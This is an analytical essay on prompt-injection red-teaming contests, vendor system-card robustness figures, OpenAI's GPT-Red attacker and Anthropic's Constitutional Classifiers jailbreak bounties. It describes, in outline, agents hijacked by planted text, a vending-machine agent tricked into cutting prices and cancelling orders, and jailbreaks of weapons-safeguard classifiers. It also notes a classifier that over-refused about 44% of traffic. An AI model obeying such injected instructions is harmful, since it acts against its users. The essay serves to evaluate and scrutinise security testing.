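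A sponsor can gain an advantage in these contests without cheating. Companies tend to propose tests of problems they have already worked on, and by late 2025 Anthropic was advertising its models' resistance to prompt injection. A company that helps write the scenarios also learns what kind of situation the testers have in mind.

The ranking doesn't follow the sponsorship closely. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* lists Amazon among the Arena's general sponsors that autumn, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute. Amazon had also helped design the scenarios, but its Nova models did badly. So did SecAlign, a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection, which finished well behind the Claude and GPT families. xAI isn't among the companies credited with the design, yet its Grok 4 held up about as well as OpenAI's models when Gray Swan later ran a common set of successful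 attacks against every model. The models' anonymity helps explain this, since contestants couldn't deliberately favour a sponsor or target its rival. An experienced contestant might recognise a model from its style, but would gain little from sparing it.

The same rerun supports Anthropic's first place more firmly than Google's last place. Only 2.5% of the attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, the lowest rate of any model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 45%, which was better than Alibaba's Qwen3 VL at 53% and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier at 51%. Gemini may have finished last in the contest by a wide margin partly because of where contestants chose to spend their time.

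Gray Swan has strong reasons not to embarrass its customers. Its *Latest News* announces a $40 million funding round and says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its platform. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, the company offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". *Research-First AI Security*, also from Gray Swan, lists Zico Kolter, one of the paper's senior authors, as co-founder and chief scientist. OpenAI appointed him to its board in August 2024.

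Gray Swan published results that embarrassed some of the sponsors, which counts in its favour. The finding that every model is vulnerable is weaker evidence of independence, because Gray Swan also sells monitoring and protection for agents, and Dziemian's post on the contest ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. The paper also reports, by name, that one customer's model was much safer than another's, which would have been harder for the company to publish.

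Government institute staff, whom the developers don't pay, had a role in both contests. Gray Swan (2025) announced the US AI Safety Institute as a co-judge of the earlier agent contest on 2 April, four days before it closed. The American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its British counterpart advised on the later contest's scoring and scenarios and co-wrote the paper.

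Government bodies have been less useful as a second public source. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that models "differed sharply" but doesn't attach a contest result to any of them. It names DeepSeek only to cite an earlier CAISI evaluation, in which the Chinese company's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones, and doesn't mention that an American model came last in this contest. Governments have favourites too, and a reader who relied on CAISI's post would get a different picture of the field from a reader of the paper.

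### Who gets the attacks

Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The two government institutes received everything. The public got the scenarios, the judging software, and 95 attacks, about 1% of the successful ones, that had worked on Qwen but failed against every closed model. Gray Swan also offers to run outsiders' models against the benchmark it built from the contest's attacks.

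Gray Swan has good reason to withhold the rest, since publishing working attacks would help criminals and spoil the benchmark. But the arrangement also gives sponsors more than publicity, because they get new attacks on their own products from hundreds of people for a sum that would buy little professional testing. Anthropic may have received the most valuable set. Gray Swan retested 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen never worked on Opus. Anthropic therefore holds a collection of attacks that work on its competitors' products, while those competitors hold few that work on Anthropic's.

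Dziemian concludes more broadly that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can probably "crack everything". The rates of 44% to 81% don't quite support that, and the sample is small, with only 44 attacks from a handful of skilled people. The direction of the effect is still convincing because it appears across the whole range of models.

Microsoft launched the LLMail-Inject contest with academic partners in December 2024. Contestants wrote emails intended to get past several defences, some developed at Microsoft, and make a simulated email assistant take an action its user hadn't requested. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) released the contest's code and all 208,095 unique submissions from 839 participants. Anyone can therefore recount the successes, calculate the success rate with a different denominator or check how much the results depended on the best few entrants,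 which nobody outside the participating institutions can do with the Gray Swan data.

Microsoft risked less by publishing the attacks from its contest, which used a mock-up running two relatively small models and so exposed no competitor's flagship product. The contest also didn't rank models for buyers. A contest between the leading commercial models probably couldn't have attracted the same sponsors if they had known that every working attack would become public. Gray Swan could still release more data than it does without publishing any attacks. A table listing the model, scenario, anonymous contestant and verdict for each chat would let outsiders check its ranking.

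### What contestants have reason to do

The rules for the 2025 agent contest, given in Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, offered fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute to the ten people with the most successes. They also offered $5,000 for newcomers and $10,000 for people who found over-refusals, cases where a model turns down a harmless request. The over-refusal prize is a good idea because a model can score well against attacks by refusing too much. But contestants respond to the prizes, and rewarding the number of successes encourages them to choose easy targets and make small variations on an attack that already works.

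In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one word changed counted as a new one. One contestant supplied 63 nearly identical successes, covering 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the contest's chats, submissions and successes. Dziemian and colleagues note that most models faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160, and conclude that the differences in success rate reflect the models. But because so few people did most of the work, models with similar numbers of attackers could still have faced different levels of skill and time spent.

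The published margins of error, such as 4.68% to 4.96% for tool-using agents, are therefore too narrow. Trajectory Labs' repeated runs likewise gave less information than 720 separate attempts would have. Opus 4.5's lead over Gemini is large enough to hold with a different set of contestants, but the gap between Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) might not.

The format also favours short attacks. A contestant had one block of text in one place, and the agent had one turn to respond, so nobody could build up an attack over several steps. In other respects contestants had it easier than criminals do, because they could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That is a strange bound, because the rates average over everyone's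 attempts, including beginners' first tries, and a skilled attacker with the same information could do considerably better.

Gray Swan ran ten of the 13 models with thinking disabled, to be fair to models without that mode, and asked vendors to switch off any default filters. Many customers, however, use thinking, filters or both. It's hard to correct for the missing thinking because its effect varies by model. When Gray Swan reran the attacks on Kimi K2 with thinking on, 30% succeeded instead of 35%, but Opus 4.6 did worse with thinking on in the Gray Swan test that Anthropic reported. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three models that had thinking enabled in the contest, came last.

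### The 2026 rounds

Gray Swan promised to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and current models, and has done so more often than that. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection AI, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

The largest contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, followed in October. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI had put up $300,000 for it, seven and a half times the 2025 prize pool, which came to less than $5 per successful attack. The new contest also tested agents in the software that customers use, which should make the results more relevant to buyers.

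Reflection entered Beam in the contest it was sponsoring and mentioned the entry in the model's technical report while the contest was still running, before anyone knew how well Beam would do. In the report, Reflection calls the event "the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date" and says that the sponsorship supports the safety ecosystem. Both claims may be true, but entering a contest doesn't show that a model is robust.

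Contests may need more money just to keep the attacks as good as they were. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people can now do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The community had grown to about 15,000 people, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep them engaged. Attack success rates could therefore fall from one round to the next because the models improved or because good attackers lost interest, and changes in the scenarios make it even harder to tell which.

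Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that have had their usual protections removed. These contests may well find the more serious weaknesses, and the public cannot know what share of Gray Swan's findings comes from them. The company says it publishes every result for its public tracker.

The tracker's newest contest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, covered 24 models. The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The spread was wider than in 2025, so a buyer's choice of model still makes a large difference under this kind of attack. GPT-6.1 Terra isn't necessarily more robust than Opus 4.5, which had a rate of 0.5%, because the two faced different scenarios and different groups of attackers.

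## How companies report prompt-injection resistance in system cards

After each of its contests, which last a few weeks, Gray Swan keeps the winning attacks and runs them against newer models. Developers report the results in their system cards. Anthropic's July 2026 claim that Opus 5 was the most robust model evaluated relied on attacks from a contest that had ended months before the model's release.

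### How contest wins become a benchmark

The first benchmark of this kind, Agent Red Teaming (ART), came out of Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models, not just the one the contestant was attacking. Anthropic then reported the chance that an attacker would succeed within one, ten and a hundred tries across 19 scenarios. By spring 2026, Claude had little room left to improve on this benchmark. According to hugobowne's *Prompt Injection Robustness*, unofficial notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, attackers given a hundred tries succeeded 4.8% of the time against that model and 75.6% of the time against the weakest Gemini model.

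A benchmark is saturated when the best models do so well that it can no longer separate them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June, Anthropic gave saturation as its reason for replacing ART. It added in July that ART also gave little signal for comparing Claude with other developers' models, which is hard to reconcile with Claude's wide lead over Gemini. Still, a company that only wanted good publicity would have kept a test on which it was so far ahead. The change mostly hurts readers who want to follow progress over time. They had already lost one series of results in February, when Anthropic stopped reporting its figure for direct injections, as VentureBeat noted.

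The replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which comes from a contest in early 2026 with 28 new scenarios. The scenarios cover coding agents and screen-operating agents as well as the tool-using agents in ART, and each successful attack causes irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money. The organisers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that had worked on many of the target models.

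The published results stop at 15 attempts, while ART's went to 100, so the benchmark can't measure what a more persistent attacker would achieve. Anthropic presents the lower number as an advantage because the new test separates models after fewer attempts. There may also be a practical reason, since dividing 1,130 attacks among 28 scenarios leaves about 40 for each, too few for 100 different attempts.

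### The July 2026 results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives most of the rates below. The figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder, which reproduced the chart.

| Model | Developer | At least one success in 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
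| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny's praise of Opus 5 and pointed readers to this chart of the numbers behind it, on page 73 of the system card.

All the models used extended thinking. The Claude models ran without safeguards, while the rivals ran on their public endpoints, which any paying developer can use. Those endpoints may include safeguards that a tester can't see or switch off. This difference could only have helped the rivals, so it doesn't explain Claude's lead. Anthropic writes that it evaluated the Claude models but doesn't say whether it or Gray Swan ran the others. It also doesn't give the rivals' reasoning settings or mention any check by the rivals' developers.

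Little data separates the best models in the single-try results. The attack success rates were 0.2% for Opus 5, 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, about two succeeded against Opus 5, six against Opus 4.8 and 35 against Sol. Anthropic's claim of an improvement over Opus 4.8 may therefore rest on a difference of about four attacks. The gap to Sol is much better supported, but Anthropic's phrase "10 times as likely to be successfully attacked" is too precise. Sol's average rate of 20.0% over 28 scenarios means that attacks succeeded in at least six of them, while the 2.0% for Opus 5 could come from just one.

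Claude is close to saturating the new benchmark less than a month after Anthropic adopted it as the main one. Anthropic has since reported an even better result for Mythos 5.1.

### Whose weaknesses the attacks exploit

A contest produces more successful attacks on weak models than on strong ones, so a benchmark built from those attacks overrepresents the weak models. The best-documented example is a set of attacks from the late 2025 contest, for which Dziemian and colleagues published results in March 2026. They included up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679 attacks against 13 models. An equal split would have been about 206 per model, but Claude Opus 4.5 accounted for only 44 because contestants had found few ways to beat it.

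Dziemian and colleagues then ran every attack against every model. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

| Model the attack first beat | Success against Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

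(The first entry is below 100% because attacks often fail when someone repeats them, even on the same model.)

Opus 4.5's overall attack success rate of 2.5% amounts to about 67 successful attacks. At least 22 of those must have come from the 44 attacks that contestants found on it, so less than 2% of the set accounted for about a third of the model's failures. If contestants had found 206 attacks on Opus 4.5, and these had succeeded as often as the 44 did, its rate would have been more than 5%.

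Other models' rates would have risen too, since attacks that beat Opus 4.5 tend to beat everything else. On those 44 attacks alone, Opus 4.5 might have had no lead over its best rival. But that test would instead be unfair to Opus 4.5, because Gray Swan would have selected the attacks for having beaten it. This selection problem also affects comparisons between generations. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed against 45% of the attacks and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, against 16%. The improvement is probably real, but up to 369 of the attacks were chosen because they had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none because they had beaten Gemini 3 Pro.

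The 1,130 attacks in Anthropic's card were chosen because they work across models. This excludes attacks that beat only a single weak model, which were the worst feature of the March set, but not attacks that work on many weak models and fail on strong ones. Anthropic doesn't give the full list of target models, the number of attacks that came from each, or how widely an attack had to transfer to qualify, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation above to check how far the same problem affects this set.

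Two of the targets, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6, are public. Anthropic warns that their scores aren't comparable with the rest, because contestants had attacked both models directly. Including Sonnet 4.6 probably puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, because the attacks in the March set that transferred best to Opus 4.5 were those that had beaten another Claude model. But Gray Swan gave developers the successful attacks on their own models after the 2025 contest. If it did so again, Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 to resist the attacks that had beaten Sonnet 4.6.

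A live contest is a better check because attackers develop new attacks against every model. For the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week bug bounty with 11 new scenarios and hidden model names. Each attacker could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so there was no reward for submitting near-copies. Attacks succeeded 0.19% of the time against both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 1.41% against Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% against GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest rate for any model was 14.29%.

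GPT-5.5's attack success rate was 16 times that of Opus 4.8 in the bounty, but less than four times as high in the stored set after 15 tries. Repeated tries narrow such ratios, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but these results show no sign that using stored attacks created Claude's lead. The selection of attacks matters more for the absolute figure. The 2.0% for Opus 5 reflects attackers who had never seen the model, and no bounty result was available at its release because Anthropic was still setting up the contest.

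Another test in the Opus 5 card more closely simulates a persistent attacker. Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan sells, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with thinking on and no safeguards, 0.56% of attempts worked, but Shade succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. With a classifier that inspects incoming material, it succeeded at least once in four.

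Anthropic lists this test as adaptive, though Shade was trained against earlier models and its methods were then transferred to Opus 5. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic cautions that Sonnet 4.6 looks worse than it should because Shade had been trained against it. By the same reasoning, Opus 5 probably looks better than it would against an attacker trained against it.

### What four developers disclose

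VentureBeat compared the prompt-injection disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta after the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026. The table gives the main differences.

| Developer and product | Where tested | Tries allowed | Safeguards | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Up to 100 for tool use, 200 for coding and computer use, 10 for browser | Rates with and without | Browser: 31.5% without, 0.5% with |
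| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors | One score, no breakdown by tries | No comparison | 0.963 |
| Google, Gemini 3 | No rate for any product type | None given | No comparison | "Increased resistance" |
| Meta, Llama with LlamaFirewall | AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks | One score, no breakdown by tries | Rates with and without | 17.6% without, 1.75% with |

Connectors link ChatGPT to a user's other services, such as email and file storage. OpenAI's score is the share of attacks that the model resisted. It fell from 0.998 for the previous model to 0.963 for its successor, which means that failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, roughly eighteenfold. OpenAI published both scores without calling the change a regression.

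OpenAI also tested only attacks it already knew about, as it had for GPT-5.2, when it described the test as one of robustness to "known prompt injection attacks". A score near 1 on such a test mainly shows that the company has fixed problems it already knew about. Results in the GPT-5.6 card also differ by product type. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on connectors but 0.910 on function calling, where the model operates a customer's own software. The model therefore failed against 9% of the function-calling attacks, and many businesses would use it in that kind of setting.

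Anthropic's browser figures need equal care, though the company supplies most of what a reader needs to interpret them. The 31.5% is the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 with thinking on and no safeguards. In 81 of the 129 test environments, at least one of ten attempts succeeded. With thinking off, the rate fell to 17.8%. Thinking had the opposite effect in the coding test, where it cut the rate from 17.44% to 7.03%.

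An attack success rate measured with safeguards means little without a date, because upgrading the safeguards can change it. In May, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 with safeguards. A month later, in the Sonnet 5 card, it reported 0.08% (one success in 1,290 attempts) for the same model in the same environments, because it had built stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's Chrome test of Opus 4.5, an earlier upgrade cut the rate from 7.6% to 1.4%.

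Anthropic says that Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, always runs with some safeguards, so no Cowork user faces the 31.5% rate for the model without safeguards. VentureBeat points out that customers who build agents on the model alone don't get that protection.

The tables also show that a newer or more expensive model isn't always safer. In the browser test without safeguards, 5.9% of attempts succeeded against Mythos Preview and 29.7% against its successor, Mythos 5. Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's cheaper line, had a rate of 0.93%, compared with 3.70% for Opus 5. These differences don't appear in the IPI ranking, where Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5.

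Google told customers that Gemini 3 resisted injections better than earlier models. This was probably true, since Dziemian and colleagues later found an improvement in their rerun, but customers couldn't use the claim to compare Gemini with other companies' models. Meta's numbers measure how well a filter protects an agent on a public benchmark. VentureBeat's comparison leaves out Muse Spark, which did better than every OpenAI model in Anthropic's chart.

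### GPT-Red

OpenAI has put more effort into automating attacks than its one-line scores suggest. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained with reinforcement learning, that searched for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a much larger version on 15 July, nine days before the Opus 5 card.

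GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. In each training exercise, it controls part of what a defending model reads, such as a web page banner or the body of an email. It sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI rewards GPT-Red when it causes a genuine failure, and rewards the defenders when they resist and still finish their original task. If they didn't have to finish the task, they could win by refusing to do anything. Both sides improve together, so GPT-Red has to keep finding new attacks. OpenAI says it used as much computing power on this as on some of its largest training runs of this type.

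Once GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and makes one-sixth as many mistakes on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark as the best model from four months earlier. It also says the training didn't reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

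There is good evidence that GPT-Red can find real weaknesses. OpenAI used it to attack an AI-run vending machine, built by Andon Labs, in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws to the people responsible, who were testing new safeguards when the post appeared.

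The comparison with human attackers is less convincing. On an internal copy of Gray Swan's 2025 arena, GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. OpenAI doesn't say how many tries each side had. The human figure also doesn't match the original contest, where participants beat even Opus 4.5, the hardest model to beat, in 35.1% of the behaviours. OpenAI must have used different people, a different selection of scenarios or a different way of counting.

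OpenAI also credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding a "novel class" of attack called Fake Chain-of-Thought, which plants text that looks like the model's own reasoning. Contestants in the Gray Swan arena had used a strategy of the same name nearly 14,000 times in late 2025. OpenAI's version was a direct injection and may have differed in other ways, but the basic idea probably wasn't new.

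Outsiders can't reproduce the 0.05% figure because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private. OECD's *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, gives the risk of misuse as the reason, and the precaution is sensible. The figure is also partly circular because, although OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in environments kept out of training, it used the same attacker whose methods the model had learned to resist.

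GPT-5.6 itself is public, however, so others can attack it by different means. Gray Swan's IPI benchmark shows almost no gain. Attackers succeeded within 15 tries 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't refute OpenAI's claims, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 against GPT-Red's predecessors, and its most striking claims concern direct injections, while the IPI benchmark covers indirect ones. But indirect injections are the bigger danger for someone whose agent reads email, and on those OpenAI reported in its July post only that its models resisted more than 97% of attacks on several older benchmarks.

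OpenAI gave fuller figures in an update to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported. Sol's failure rate against indirect attacks was 3.77%, about 75 times its rate against direct ones. The update also covered the two cheaper GPT-5.6 models, which makes it possible to compare OpenAI's results with Gray Swan's for three models:

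| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests, average per attempt | Gray Swan's IPI benchmark, within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

OpenAI's and Gray Swan's tests rank the three models in opposite order. Luna is slightly the safest in OpenAI's tests and by far the easiest to attack in Gray Swan's, so a customer choosing between Luna and Sol would reach opposite conclusions depending on which results they used. Perhaps all three models learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack about equally well, but the larger ones were better at recognising attacks written by humans.

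Anthropic's lead in the July chart was real, but OpenAI's newer models may have closed the gap since then. GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest attack success rate in Gray Swan's November contest.

### Headlines and buyers

A company that publishes detailed results gives journalists more to criticise. The Decoder's "alarmingly often" headline was about Opus 4.5, the best performer in the test, and the rivals' rates of up to 92% appeared only in the text. One heading in VentureBeat's comparison was about Anthropic's browser agent getting hijacked 31.5% of the time. VentureBeat argued that the figure counted in Anthropic's favour, because none of the other three companies had published anything comparable. But someone who read only the heading would have thought worse of Anthropic without changing their opinion of Google.

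The same openness also led to The Decoder's flattering headline about Opus 5 in the browser. The card also reported that Shade succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios, which could have supported a much harsher headline. Even expert readers tend to pass on the result without its conditions. Schneier reproduced Anthropic's paragraph on the IPI benchmark but not the one before it, where Anthropic explains how the organisers chose the attacks and that only the Claude models were certain to have run without safeguards. He did add his own caution that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case.

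Evidence that buyers reward disclosure is weaker. In February VentureBeat wrote that procurement teams were starting to ask for measured security data, but it didn't name any of those teams. Its later comparison advised buyers to treat any type of product without a published attack success rate as untested, and to require vendors to test with an adaptive attacker and let outsiders try to break the system. If many large customers followed this advice, Anthropic would gain and Google would have to publish more. But neither article gives an example of a company that chose a model because of its attack success rate.

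Anthropic has kept publishing its tables when the results were embarrassing, including a decline in coding from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and a jump in the browser rate for Mythos 5. It evidently thinks disclosure is worth the bad headlines. OpenAI published one score for GPT-5.5 in April and separate indirect-injection rates for three models in August, ten days after Anthropic had published its own figures for the same models. The timing may be a coincidence, since OpenAI had already begun to publicise GPT-Red, but a company gains less from silence once a competitor can test its models and publish the results. In July, customers could read that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 0.05% of the time, according to OpenAI, or 20.0% of the time, according to Anthropic, and both figures were accurate for the tests behind them.

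## Prize challenges for jailbreak safeguards: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A developer can look for new attacks by offering a prize to anyone who breaks a defence. If nobody claims the prize, the company can advertise that too. Anthropic has run several such challenges for Constitutional Classifiers, safeguards meant to stop people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

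The "constitution" is a written list of content to allow and content to block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many sample questions and answers of both kinds. Anthropic has some of them translated and others rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, then trains two classifiers on the results. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks Claude's answer as it appears and stops it if it looks harmful.

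### The private challenge

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first prize challenge for the classifiers. Anthropic ran it through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties (programmes that pay people for reporting flaws). About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, of whom an estimated 183 actively took part. Over two months, they tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions.

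Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give, and the full prize required ten such answers. No one met this standard in an estimated 4,720 hours of work. Anthropic publicized the figure as "over 3,000 hours" because the estimate's 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417. Entrants submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

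One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced the jailbreak to a programming error that let users receive a little more of an answer after the classifier had flagged it, and didn't count the report. Excluding it is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but a real attacker could have used the error.

A bigger problem was that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which helped make it robust but left it far too restrictive to sell. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%, and it blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone. When they applied the same improvements to the full list of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

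Human testers hadn't attacked either improved version when the paper appeared. They had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, while the 95% figure comes from a static test of a different system. Anthropic's post distinguishes between the two results, but VentureBeat led its launch-day coverage with the 95% figure.

### The public demonstration

Anthropic ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. It probably used the version that needed less compute, which covered the same subject, though Anthropic's post doesn't specify. The company counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

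The challenge had no prize at first, but on 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed them all in the first five days, but four entrants did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one entry, from a team of two, to be universal and another to be borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000, including prizes it hadn't promised.

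The Decoder, which had reported the launch figures, updated its story with a headline about hackers beating the system within days. The two challenges agree better than the headlines suggest, though. Suppose entrants in the private challenge had found universal jailbreaks at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours. They would have found 1.3 on average in 4,720 hours, and the chance of finding none would have been

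e^(−4,720/3,700) ≈ 28%

So the private challenge could easily have produced no winner even if its system was no stronger than the one that fell.

### What counts as a win

The number of winners in both challenges depends on how strictly one defines a win:

| Challenge | What counts as a win | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Private, ten questions | One report answers all ten in at least half detail | 0 |
| Private, ten questions | One report answers seven or more in at least half detail | 9 |
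| Private, ten questions | One report answers six or more in full detail | 0 |
| Public, eight questions | An entrant answers all eight by any means | 4 |
| Public, eight questions | One method answers all eight, including the borderline case | 2 |
| Public, eight questions | One method answers all eight, by Anthropic's ruling | 1 |

Anthropic has a good reason for the strict definition. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so a jailbreak that works only some of the time may leave the novice stuck. If a process has ten steps and each independently has a 60% chance of yielding a detailed answer, the chance that all ten do is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model and acknowledge that real steps aren't independent or equally hard. The argument is also weaker for an attacker with some training, who may need help with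 only one or two steps.

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. The demonstration supports this objection, since two entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions using methods that Anthropic didn't consider universal. A universal jailbreak would have helped them more only with questions beyond those eight.

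The nine near-misses in the private challenge are harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores imply, since entrants had learned how to raise their scores from the automated grader, for example with very long answers that picked up extra points. The demonstration's grader made the opposite mistake, scoring some answers too low and sometimes refusing to grade an answer at all. Anthropic found that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run.

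### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign that judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. A first check that uses very little computation reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more. The added computation is 3.5% of what the older design needed.

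In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, but their updated version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the redesign.

Anthropic also paid people to attack four successive systems, again using a set of eight questions. It called a jailbreak "high-risk" if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail.

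| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier reading question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the final version the most robust of the four. That may be true, but it also received the fewest attempts, 198,000. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage version's rate, they would have produced one or none nearly half the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payment scheme between tests, which makes the rates harder to compare. The evidence that the final version uses less compute is much better than the evidence that it is more robust.

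When Anthropic announced the redesign in January 2026, it wrote that the first-generation classifiers "came close" and that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak. The table lists four more against a later build of the same design, which guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These probably came from a second private bounty in 2025, for which Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000.

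### What an unclaimed prize proves

Companies selling encryption software ran contests like these in the 1990s. Schneier (1998), in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, called them "a terrible way to demonstrate security". His best example is FEAL, an encryption method whose inventors offered a prize in the mid-1980s to anyone who could decode a sample message. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly by other means.

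Schneier's first objection was that the rules were usually unfair to the attacker, who often didn't know how the product worked. Anthropic's rules were fairer. It described the system's architecture to entrants in the private challenge and told them which of their answers had passed. In the demonstration, it graded answers automatically and left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a real attacker would have had no grader and might have faced an updated defence. But entrants couldn't inspect the classifiers, which a cryptographer would expect to be able to do.

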